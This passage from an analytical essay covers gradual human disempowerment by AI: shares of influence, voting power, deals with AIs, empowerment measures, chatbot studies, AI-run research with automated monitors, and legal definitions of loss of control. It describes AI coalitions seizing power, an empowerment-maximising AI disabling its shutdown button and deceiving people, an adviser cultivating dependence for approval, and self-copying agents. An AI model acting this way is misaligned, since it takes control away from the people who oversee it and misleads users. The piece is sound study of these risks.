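This makes an unopposed slide into disempowerment much less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites failed to stop the machines. Later workers did win better conditions, but largely because factories could not operate without them. The writers could likewise strike because studios still needed scripts. Strikes lose their force if institutions stop needing people, so resistance is most likely to work early, when the danger is hardest to see.

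Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as global, even though the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions and are likely to adopt AI at different speeds. This objection is harder to answer. One large region might keep people in charge and later help others to recover. It would probably grow more slowly than its rivals, but it would not have to match them as long as it could feed and defend itself. Showing that disempowerment would be global requires explaining why no such region could survive.

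### Would the owners keep control?

AI companies have human owners, so a gradual shift of power to AI might really be a shift to a few rich people. That would still be alarming, but many remedies would be different. Governments could break up companies, spread ownership more widely or limit political donations, and they would not need to worry that AI systems as a group were replacing humanity.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough to keep anyone in charge. AI systems may work too quickly and on too large a scale for their owners to follow, and some systems might end up owning themselves. The paper also cites the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth and gives the English aristocracy in the industrial revolution as an example. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their example does not show that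 today's owners would lose it to machines.

Christiano's investors are a better example of owners losing control. They keep their shares and legal rights, but the advisers they rely on decide what happens. To find out whether owners like these have any power, one would have to see what happened when they ordered something that reduced profits. They would still be in control if the company complied, but not if they always got a persuasive report explaining why the order was impractical.

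Both outcomes could happen, one after the other. AI might first concentrate power in the hands of its owners, who would then gradually lose it to the systems they relied on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the paper as useful for showing how competition contributes to the dangers of misaligned AI and concentrated power. On that reading, gradual disempowerment partly explains how more familiar catastrophes could come about.

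### Would it end in a seizure of power?

People who had lost influence but still lived comfortably might not stay comfortable for long. AI systems that already ran the economy and the army could take whatever people still controlled. Kokotajlo imagines Christiano's second story ending in a coup, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and overturn the human order. The gradual loss of influence would then only prepare the way for an ordinary takeover, and the coalition would end up with something like a decisive strategic advantage.

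This may well be what would happen if the systems had aims of their own. Even then, the point of no return might come years before the army ignored its generals. Efforts to keep people in important jobs, or human soldiers in the army, would have to succeed before the point of no return.

Catastrophe does not require a coup, though. Suppose the automated police always obey the law, but the law comes from legislators who no longer understand what they are voting for and rely on AI to explain it. Nobody has seized power, yet people can no longer use the state to get what they want. Research that makes AI systems obedient would prevent the coup but would do little to help the legislators. The disagreement matters in practice because if every gradual scenario ended in a coup, aligning individual systems might be enough to avert disaster, but Kulveit and colleagues think it is not.

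### When the automated economy becomes a catastrophe

In the Automated economy scenario, people live well while AI systems run every firm and state, and nothing has collapsed in the way Kasirzadeh describes. The scenario takes it as given that AI has replaced people in these roles, so there is no need to argue about whether competition would lead to that.

The case is catastrophic if people permanently lose the ability to change the economy's direction, because they would then depend on institutions that had stopped needing them. If they kept that ability, they would be like a rich family that has left its affairs to a manager. The arrangement would be risky and might be expensive to undo, but the family could still hire somebody else.

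The institutions could go on treating people well, out of habit or because somebody had designed them carefully. Settlement raised the question of whether humanity's loss of power would then be a catastrophe in itself. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people largely because they need them, the good treatment would probably not last, and nobody would be able to restore it. People's present comfort is therefore weak evidence that the automated economy is safe. We would learn more from knowing whether the firms would obey if their owners told them to give up a tenth of their profits, and whether the owners could replace any that refused.

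## Human control measured as a share

People in an automated economy might keep some control without keeping all of it. Some writers on AI risk therefore ask what share of influence over the future humans will hold, rather than whether anyone will dominate. A share can describe a slow decline in human influence, even if no single AI system becomes dominant.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* defines power as flexible influence over the future and says that humanity now has 100% of it. On this view, worrying about existential risk from AI means worrying that AI systems will one day have roughly 100%. That can happen only if humanity gives up power irreversibly, which people would presumably do only by mistake.

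The human share of influence is *H*/(*H* + *A*), where *H* is the influence of humans and *A* is the influence of AI systems. Deciding what to count as influence is the hard part.

### Influence, wealth or galaxies

Christiano uses people's share of influence over the future to explain how they could lose out from AI that makes them richer. The economist Robin Hanson had read Christiano's story of gradual failure as a prediction of enormous "agency rents", the extra gains an agent such as an employee can extract because the employer cannot monitor the work perfectly. Hanson objected that economic research on such relationships gives no reason to expect rents that large. Tom Davidson and a co-author put the objection to Christiano and quote his answer in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. Christiano thinks AI will probably increase people's absolute wealth, much as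 a richer China makes Americans better off, unless the two sides come into conflict. But he says people would still lose something, because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future".

Davidson and his co-author are not sure why the share should matter more than the total, but they suggest it is because influence is zero-sum and resources are finite. This explanation fits the distant future better than the next few decades. AI systems can get better at curing diseases without making humans worse at it. But once all the matter within reach is in use, one group can gain only what another gives up, so a group's share determines its total.

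The LessWrong post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* measures that final stock of resources by how much of the matter and computing power in the reachable universe (about 4 billion galaxies) will belong to humanity and its descendants. By this measure, people can live extremely well and still be almost completely disempowered. Zvi Mowshowitz also describes gradual disempowerment as AI systems holding a growing share of real resources, but he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

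Humans' shares of wealth, decisions and long-run resources can differ. Christiano's misled investors own a great deal but decide almost nothing, while voters with no property may still decide a great deal. The time at which the share is measured also matters. A share of 0.01% of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, half the area of Belgium and too little for eight billion people to live on, whereas 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

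### A takeover without a date

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that humans own 95% of the world's capital and AI systems own 5%. Human capital grows by 3% a year and AI capital by 30%. After *t* years, the human share is

95 × 1.03^*t* / (95 × 1.03^*t* + 5 × 1.3^*t*).

The two sides are equal when (1.3/1.03)^*t* = 19, which happens after about 12.6 years.

| Year | Human capital | AI capital | Human share |
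|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 5 | 110 | 19 | 86% |
| 10 | 128 | 69 | 65% |
| 15 | 148 | 256 | 37% |
| 20 | 172 | 950 | 15% |

Nobody seizes anything in this example, and after 20 years people are about 80% richer than when they started. Their share falls by about one percentage point in the first year and by nearly six points in the year around parity, but no particular day stands out as the moment when AI gained a decisive strategic advantage.

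The example assumes that humans own very little of the fastest-growing capital. If people owned the AI companies and reinvested the returns, their capital would also grow by 30% a year and their share would stay at 95%. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" generalizes this point. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, humans with similar resources and aligned AI could use a similar one. It fails if people spend their returns while AI systems save theirs, or if people hand their money to a system they wrongly trust.

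AI systems would also have to acquire their first 5%. Davidson and his co-author think they would do so through agency rents, and that these rents could grow as AI does work that people find harder to check. Competition pushes rents down, because AIs are easy to copy and an employer with many equally good agents to choose from can pick the one that takes the least. Some systems could not save anything, because their operators switch them off after each task. If rents stay close to zero, AI systems will not become rich in their own right, although their owners might.

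People could also redistribute the gains. In the first year, a tax of about 20% on AI capital, paid out to humans, would hold the human share at 95% and move only 1.2% of the world's capital. If people waited until their share fell to half and then tried to hold it there, they would have to move nearly 6% of the world's capital every year. Whether they could still impose such a tax depends on who makes the laws, which their share of capital doesn't determine.

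### Equal shares, unequal control

As a second example, suppose that 100 votes decide every question by simple majority. Humans hold 49 votes and a single AI bloc holds 51. The bloc decides every question, so humans have no power.

Now suppose the AI votes belong to two independent blocs, one with 26 votes and the other with 25. Any two of the three parties can form a majority. The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often a party is critical, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without it. The winning coalitions here are the three pairs and all three parties together. Each party is critical in two of the pairs, and no party is critical when all three vote together. Humans therefore hold two of the six critical positions, which gives them a third of the voting power.

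Humans have 49% of the votes in both cases, and with the same share they could even be close to all-powerful. If 51 separate AI systems had one vote each and decided by tossing a coin, humans would need the support of only two of them and would almost never lose. Human power depends on whether the AI systems act together, which is also what Carlsmith's idea of a coordination advantage is about. If the blocs with 26 and 25 votes formed a permanent alliance, humans would have no power, even though they would still have 49% of the votes.

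The voting rule matters as much as the alliances. If a new law needed 67 votes, humans with 49 could block it, and they would keep this veto until they fell below 34. But a veto only preserves existing laws. People who discovered that one of these laws was ruining them could not repeal it without AI votes.

Human voting shares might also fall much faster than human wealth. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider AI systems with moral status that can copy themselves quickly. Once these systems formed a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control. They could then legally rewrite the rules on taxes and property, and humans who began with most of the capital could lose it.

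Combining the two illustrations shows that a smooth measure can miss a sharp loss of control. If votes follow capital, as at a shareholders' meeting, and all the AI systems vote together, humans go from winning every vote to winning none as their share falls from 51% to 49%. Around parity, that takes about four months, and their share of capital declines smoothly throughout. Slow development here still produces the sharp threshold that decisive strategic advantage requires.

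Thresholds also arise outside voting. A country that can grow only half the food it needs cannot feed itself, and a deterrent too weak to survive a first strike may deter nobody. However, people would probably not lose control of all their institutions at once. If they lost control of a thousand companies, courts and councils at different times over 30 years, their overall control would decline fairly smoothly, even if each loss happened overnight. Measuring control as a share is therefore most misleading where one institution can overrule all the others, or where a single alliance could capture many of them together.

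### What a given share is worth

The third illustration compares a risk with a certain loss. In one future, humans have a 10% chance of losing all their influence and a 90% chance of keeping all of it. In the other, they are certain to permanently keep 85% of it. Suppose complete human control is worth 100 and no control is worth 0.

If value is proportional to the share, the gamble has an expected value of 90 and the permanent cut leaves 85, so the cut is worse. If value instead rises with the square root of the share, an 85% share is worth about 92, so the gamble is worse. More generally, if value is proportional to the share raised to some power, the gamble is worse when that power is below about 0.65.

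Proportional value suits someone who thinks a second galaxy full of happy people is as good as the first. If additional resources seem to matter less and less, the square root fits better. People who disagree about this could agree on every forecast about AI and still give opposite advice about which danger to tackle, because they differ in what they value.

As in Settlement, the comparison also depends on what AI systems would do with their 15% share. Suppose that "losing everything" means a pandemic kills all humans and leaves no AI behind, and that resources in AI hands are worth a fraction *x* of what they would be worth in human hands. With proportional value, the loss from the permanent cut is now 15 × (1 − *x*). The cut is less bad than the gamble if *x* is more than a third.

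A forecast that humans will keep 20% is therefore incomplete. To judge it, people need to know what the 20% is a share of, what rule turns that share into decisions, and how the value of the future depends on it.

Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human point of view, the value of more resources levels off very early. They compare giving humans all resources with giving them 0.01% and leaving the rest to digital minds that can turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently. The 0.01% could be more than 90% as desirable for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. With the square-root function, the same share would be worth only 1% as much as having everything. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would think this split about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything.

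Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that very few futures would come close to the best possible by their standards. It calls a view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would. On a fussy view, humans could keep 100% of control and still miss most of the value they might have achieved, so their share of control would indicate how much they could do but not how well things would go.

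### Dividing the future by agreement

How much humans and AI systems value larger shares also affects whether they could agree to divide the future. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* starts from a case in which humans form one coalition, AI systems form another, and both value resources in proportion to the amount. Neither can gain from trade, because every galaxy one side gains, the other loses. Even if humans would settle for less, they may struggle to make a convincing offer. Suppose people sincerely promise the AI systems 50% of future resources and have a 50% chance of keeping the promise, and the systems discount it by another half because they cannot fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5% of future resources to them. That might dissuade them from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but probably not from one with a 30% chance.

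Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* similarly argues that a powerful AI that always wants more may ignore any deal that doesn't give it a substantial share of control over the future. If humans have to promise half of that control to stay safe, they may lose more from the deal than from the risk it removes.

Other AI systems might be satisfied with much less. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers systems that would be mostly content with a millionth of the universe's resources, and suggests that they might well get it without a formal deal. If one person in a thousand were grateful for their help and gave them a thousandth of an average person's resources, that would be a millionth of the total. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that payments on the order of ten cents a day might be enough for systems that strongly prefer a small, certain gain to a large,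 risky one. Nobody yet knows which of these preferences, if any, future systems will have.

Growth could also make agreement easier. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers a thousandfold expansion of resources, assuming that their value rises with the logarithm of their amount. A party that now holds half of everything would gain about 92% as much by keeping half after the expansion as by holding nine tenths. If a failed attempt to take the larger share would leave that party with only what it has now, the attempt would be worthwhile only with at least a 92% chance of success. But this calculation assumes that the attempt would put the whole expansion at risk, so it would give no reason for restraint to an AI that could safely wait until the expansion was over and then take the rest.

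### Whose share is it?

Humanity's total share of resources does not show how people divide it. Suppose that humans hold 40% of the world's resources, but one person owns 39% and the other eight billion hold the remaining 1%. A forecaster who looked only at the total would think this world was far better for humans than one in which they shared 2% equally, though nearly everyone would have twice as much in the second world.

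This problem becomes worse if governments treat the human share as a target. They could reach 100% by letting the founder of one company command every AI system in the world. Reporting the largest holder's share separately from everyone else's would reveal this concentration of control, which no single percentage can show. Most people might even have more say in a world where thousands of AI systems balance one another than in one where humans as a species control everything.

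It also isn't obvious who counts as human. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes any minds that grow out of present human civilisation, even if few are biological, and excludes alien AI systems that humanity would not endorse on reflection. Suppose a million people copy their minds into computers and each copy makes a thousand more. This definition places the resulting billion minds in the human share. Someone who counted only biological people would count the copies as non-human and might describe the same world as a takeover.

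### One per cent for good

The permanent 1% that humans hold in Settlement could be 1% of the Earth's land, an area slightly smaller than Mongolia, or 1% of the reachable universe, about 40 million galaxies.

If the AI systems waste their share, humanity keeps 1% of the possible value on the proportional view and 10% on the square-root view, so Settlement would be an existential catastrophe on either view. But on Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, humans would keep more than 90% of what they could reasonably want, because their 1% share is a hundred times the 0.01% in the example.

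*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a small permanent share as a great loss, even if no one suffers. People could have almost everything superintelligent technology can provide, but they could never grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge, because that takes more matter and computing power than their share would give them. In the very distant future, when usable energy runs short, their civilisation would also have to shrink or end sooner.

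How much humanity has lost depends on what it would otherwise have had. If it would never have left the solar system without these AI systems, 40 million galaxies is an enormous gain. The post argues that humanity could have waited, since nearly all of the galaxies would still be there even if people took another thousand years to build superintelligence safely. That comparison is fair only if humanity could wait that long and survive its other dangers in the meantime. The post also argues that a civilisation able to enforce such a pause could probably manage those dangers, since people cause nearly all of them.

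The other uncertainty is whether a small share would last. AI systems that cared about humans only slightly might still preserve them, because doing so would take so few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce their eventual resources by well under a billionth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might give AI systems that much concern for us, similar to what most people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

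A commenter on the post thinks this balance is very fragile, because humans would die out if the systems cared slightly less about them and would get a share of real power if the systems cared slightly more. Another repeats the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that the sunlight Earth needs is about as small a part of the Sun's output as a few dollars are of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. The reply is that billionaires do give to causes that catch their attention, and humanity as a whole would be hard to overlook. That makes survival plausible, but the size of humanity's share would still depend on the AI systems' generosity.

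Shulman and Bostrom also think it is easier to describe a good division than to keep one side from violating the other's interests afterwards. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and would design their successors to want the same. Humans would then depend on the majority's motives as well as on their own 1% share.

Even a guaranteed share might not protect the people who are alive now. In reply to a commenter, the post's author concedes that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let humanity die and recreate it later from genetic data and internet archives. The recreated humanity would still receive its 1%, but the eight billion people alive now would be dead.

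## Attempts to measure how much control people keep

Nobody has measured humanity's share of control over its future, partly because the figure means little until someone defines the total. Researchers have begun with quantities that are easier to define, such as how many goals a person could reach or how often someone follows an AI system's advice. These measures may be informative about one person's situation but much less so about humanity's.

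### Counting the goals people can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure of human power that an AI system could use to choose its actions. The system estimates how likely people would be to reach each goal they might have, without trying to find out what they actually want. A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which a person lives by the sea.

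For one person and one goal, the capability *C* is the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay. It is 1 if the person has already reached the goal and 0 if the person never can. The estimate allows for people's mistakes and for what they expect others to do. The person's individual power is then

*I* = log₂(Σ *C*^ζ),

where the sum runs over all the person's possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who can choose between eight goals with certainty has a power of 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. Unreliable options count for less. Someone who is sure of one goal and has an even chance of reaching each of four others has only 1 bit, because 1 + 4 × 0.5² = 2.

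To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂(Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)),

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. If ξ is 1, two people who hold 6 bits between them can have very different totals.

| First person | Second person | Aggregate power *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |
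| 6 bits | 0 bits | −0.02 bits |

If ξ is 3, cutting one person's power from 1 bit to 0 does more harm than seven others could make up for, however far their power rose above 1 bit. A government therefore could not score highly by giving one company founder command of everything, even though humans would then have 100% of the control.

Long-term power covers the present and all later times *u*:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^(*u*−*t*) 2^(−η*P*))^ρ].

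Here *t* is the present, E is the average over possible futures, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later times count for less. A larger η penalises periods in which people have little power, and a larger ρ penalises uncertainty.

Oddly, if the population doubled and everyone kept the same individual power, *P* would fall by 1 bit. This makes it hard to use the measure to compare populations of different sizes, though it can still be used to compare two futures for the same people. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems, along with disputes over who counts as human.

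A bigger difficulty is that *P* combines what individuals can do, whereas much of humanity's control is collective. Suppose one worldwide vote will permanently decide whether AI systems may own land, and both results are equally likely. One voter among billions has almost no effect, so *C* is about 0.5 for each result, and the two results together add 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum in the formula for that voter's power. If an AI system rigs the vote in advance, *C* becomes 1 for one result and 0 for the other, so they add 1. This raises every voter's score, although humanity has lost control of the decision. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring what groups can achieve together instead, which might avoid this problem.

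An AI system that tried to increase *L* might also resist being switched off. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simple models, a person benefits from the system's help and has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Under most settings, the system disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if it expects the person to press either button too often. It also does so if the person would lose too much power without its help, so the people who depended on it most would be the least able to pause it.

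Heitzig and Potham expect other side effects. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them all to a worse outcome. It might gain more power than it gives people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They are not sure that any of this is undesirable, since the system would do it only to raise human power as they measure it. But a system that nobody can destroy is close to what Critch and Krueger warn against, even if it scores well on that measure.

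So far the measure exists only in theory and in small models. Applying it to a real society would require a model of how that society works and how people would behave under every goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop ways of estimating the measure.

### Losing control to an adviser

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how people might come to rely on an AI system that only gives advice, and so lose control even though they are free to ignore it. For example, a driver might begin by checking an assistant's directions and, after a year of good ones, be unable to find the way alone.

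In Oberman's model, reliance is the fraction of a person's actions that follow an adviser's advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done without it. Reliance grows when the adviser sends messages that encourage dependence and may fade when those messages stop.

The disempowerment index is the value a person could have attained with no adviser, minus the value they can now expect while relying on one. Both are judged by the person's original goals. Oberman proves that

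index = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice.

Displacement is the damage the adviser has already done to the person's situation. For example, someone who sold a house on bad advice can't get it back by ignoring the adviser's next suggestion. The lost guarantee is how much less the person can now be sure of attaining, whatever the adviser says. The credit lowers the index when advice turns out better than the worst the adviser could have given, so the index is negative if the adviser leaves the person better off than they would have been alone.

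In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they would always choose the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one. Each dependence-building message closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. After 64 messages, reliance is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The person now completes the hard task in 53% of rounds, so the index is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 per round.

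This can happen even if gaining power is not one of the adviser's goals. In the example, the adviser earns approval ratings, and people who rely on it more rate it higher. Each dependence-building message lowers its approval by 0.1 points immediately but raises its later ratings. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, its best plan is to send 64 of these messages and then stop, because the later gains from another message would no longer make up for the immediate loss. The adviser has no reason to send any if the operator resets the relationship every 15 rounds, but it does if the resets come every 16 rounds.

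If reliance stays at 47% but the adviser starts recommending the hard task, the person completes it every time and the index falls to zero. Yet the adviser could change its recommendation tomorrow, and the person can still be sure of completing the task only 53% of the time. The lost guarantee is therefore a better measure of control than the whole index. Oberman bases this measure on Pettit's idea of freedom, which Sparrow also uses in his objection to friendly superintelligence.

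The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. It also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they stop using. Oberman adds that the model's guarantees cover one relationship at a time, not society as a whole.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and a third, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

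In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, the potential for a distorted view of reality is severe when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot, and the potential for acting against one's own values is severe when a user asks the chatbot to decide almost everything.

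One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Being within one level is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
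| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The last two rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. Even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

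Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise followed the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain.

The people giving feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may also have changed. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 rated conversations are worrying and 3,000 others are complaints about basic errors. If better models reduce those complaints to 1,000, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though the number of worrying conversations is the same. A shift towards more personal topics does not fully explain the trend, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

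Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that dependence can lead to approval, although the study did not test whether one causes the other. Users were less pleased when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it.

These findings concern how people think and act within their circumstances, not how much power they have to change them. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values can be situationally empowered, and so could everyone in the automated economy if they knew they had lost control of it. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than situational disempowerment, but suggest a way the two could be linked. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and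 the AI distorts the teams' values, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want.

### How much of its own research Anthropic delegates

Software work looks safe by that study's standards, but companies are quickly handing it over to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

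Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates closely with people, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and says the industry has no standard method.

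A company can delegate most of its work to AI and still keep more control than a company that delegates much less. For example, AI might lead 90% of the work at a company whose engineers notice its mistakes and can stop it or redo the work themselves. At another company, AI might lead only 10% of the work, but that includes the security systems, and nobody can check what the AI does.

Anthropic's figures on monitoring are closer to a measure of control. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. In August the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

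A low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses many harmful actions. If every blocked action was harmful, about 200 harmful actions got through in August if the monitor catches 99% of them, and more than 21,000 did if it catches half. Anthropic could estimate the catch rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops.

Heavy delegation may still weaken control over time. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's warning that AI's growing role in research could make systems harder for people to understand or control. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. Diario Popular's *Anthropic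 acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that staff still used the models mainly as assistants.

METR measured the speed of progress, not how much control people keep. But speed can affect control, because if the same number of people oversee twice as much progress, each advance gets half as much of their attention. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

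### Indicators for economies and governments

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole societies. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. For politics, they suggest tracking how large a part AI plays in making policy, and how complex legislation becomes, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

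Labour's share can fall even while workers grow richer. If output tripled while the share fell from 60% to 30%, workers would earn 50% more in total, but the economy would depend on them less, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A falling share would be a useful early warning, but it would not show who was in control, because people might still own all the machines and be able to command them. A government could also keep the share at 60% by paying people to do jobs nobody needed.

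The complexity of legislation is a weaker indicator of how much control people keep. Tax law was too complicated for most people to understand long before AI could draft it, and legislators can understand a long bill if they have honest summaries.

A more direct indicator would be how often human decisions take effect when AI systems advise against them. Suppose a court overturns 100 of an AI-run agency's decisions each year. If the agency used to comply with all 100 rulings and now complies with only 60, the court has lost some control. But if the court starts overturning only five decisions a year, either the agency has improved or the judges have stopped checking. To find out which, someone would have to independently review a random sample of the agency's decisions.

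### Whole societies and permanent losses

Humanity may lose much of its control even if every individual keeps nearly all of theirs. Suppose a candidate would win an election by 50.5% to 49.5%, and each voter follows an AI adviser's recommendation 2% of the time. If the adviser recommends the weaker candidate to everyone, that candidate wins with about 50.5% of the vote. The adviser has then decided the election, although each voter kept 98% of the control over their own vote.

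Measures of single institutions have a similar limit. Each of the 100 firms that drop their safety checks could have perfect control over its AI systems and still be unable to stop the competition that harms them all. A laboratory could also lose control of its systems without any lasting loss to humanity, if a government could shut them down.

Permanence is harder still to measure, because it depends on what people will be able to do in the future. Heitzig and Potham's *L* includes the future, but discounting gives a long loss and a permanent one almost the same value. Suppose that *P* is normally 3 bits and drops to 0 during a loss of control, that η and ρ are both 1, and that each year counts for 10% less than the one before. *L* is then about −2.3 if the loss lasts five years and about −3.3 if it lasts fifty. If the loss lasts forever, *L* is less than 0.01 bits lower than in the fifty-year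 case. A smaller discount would separate the last two cases, but *L* would then depend on forecasts centuries ahead.

Oberman's displacement term can cover permanent loss, since his model allows for bad situations that a person can never leave. But the modeller has to specify those situations in advance, and in the real world people still need to find out which ones they are. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so they could not tell whether a user recovered the following week. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 points in six months, but this does not show whether the company's staff could take the work back.

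A company could get some evidence of how reversible its dependence on AI is by regularly practising without its AI systems. If staff needed a week to restore normal work in the first year, a month in the second and six months in the third, the dependence would be getting harder to reverse. A failed drill would show only that people could not recover in the time allowed. Drills are also least practical where dependence would matter most, since a country cannot safely test itself by switching off the systems that run its power grid and food supply.

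## Loss of control in laws and official reports

Lawmakers have already written rules that depend on the idea of humanity keeping control over its future, although nobody can yet measure how much control it keeps. They call the danger "loss of control", which roughly means that people can no longer direct, constrain or shut down AI systems. Official definitions differ on how serious the loss has to be, and one seems to cover things that AI systems already do.

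### How officials came to use the term

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other pioneers of computing worried about losing control of machines long before governments did. In 2023, several hundred AI researchers and developers signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the statement did not mention loss of control, but treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. It also cautions that irreversibly losing control of some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

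The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and 29 national governments back it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) followed in July and includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess.

Two months later, on 29 September, California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the state legislature's concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", and traces parts of the law to a report by a Californian group of experts. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced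 the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would also require developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control.

Companies use the term too. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), xAI's two main categories of risk are loss of control and malicious use. METR's sample company policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), defines the term as the EU Code does.

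### Comparing the definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

The main discussion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", while the summary keeps the older wording. The two tests can give different results. Suppose AI agents copy themselves onto servers across a country, and engineers know that switching off every data centre there for a week would remove them. This case meets only the newer test, because the path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly. Now suppose that for three days nobody knows how to remove the agents, and then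 someone finds a cheap software fix. During those three days the case meets only the older test, because there is no clear path to regaining control, even though regaining it turns out to cost very little.

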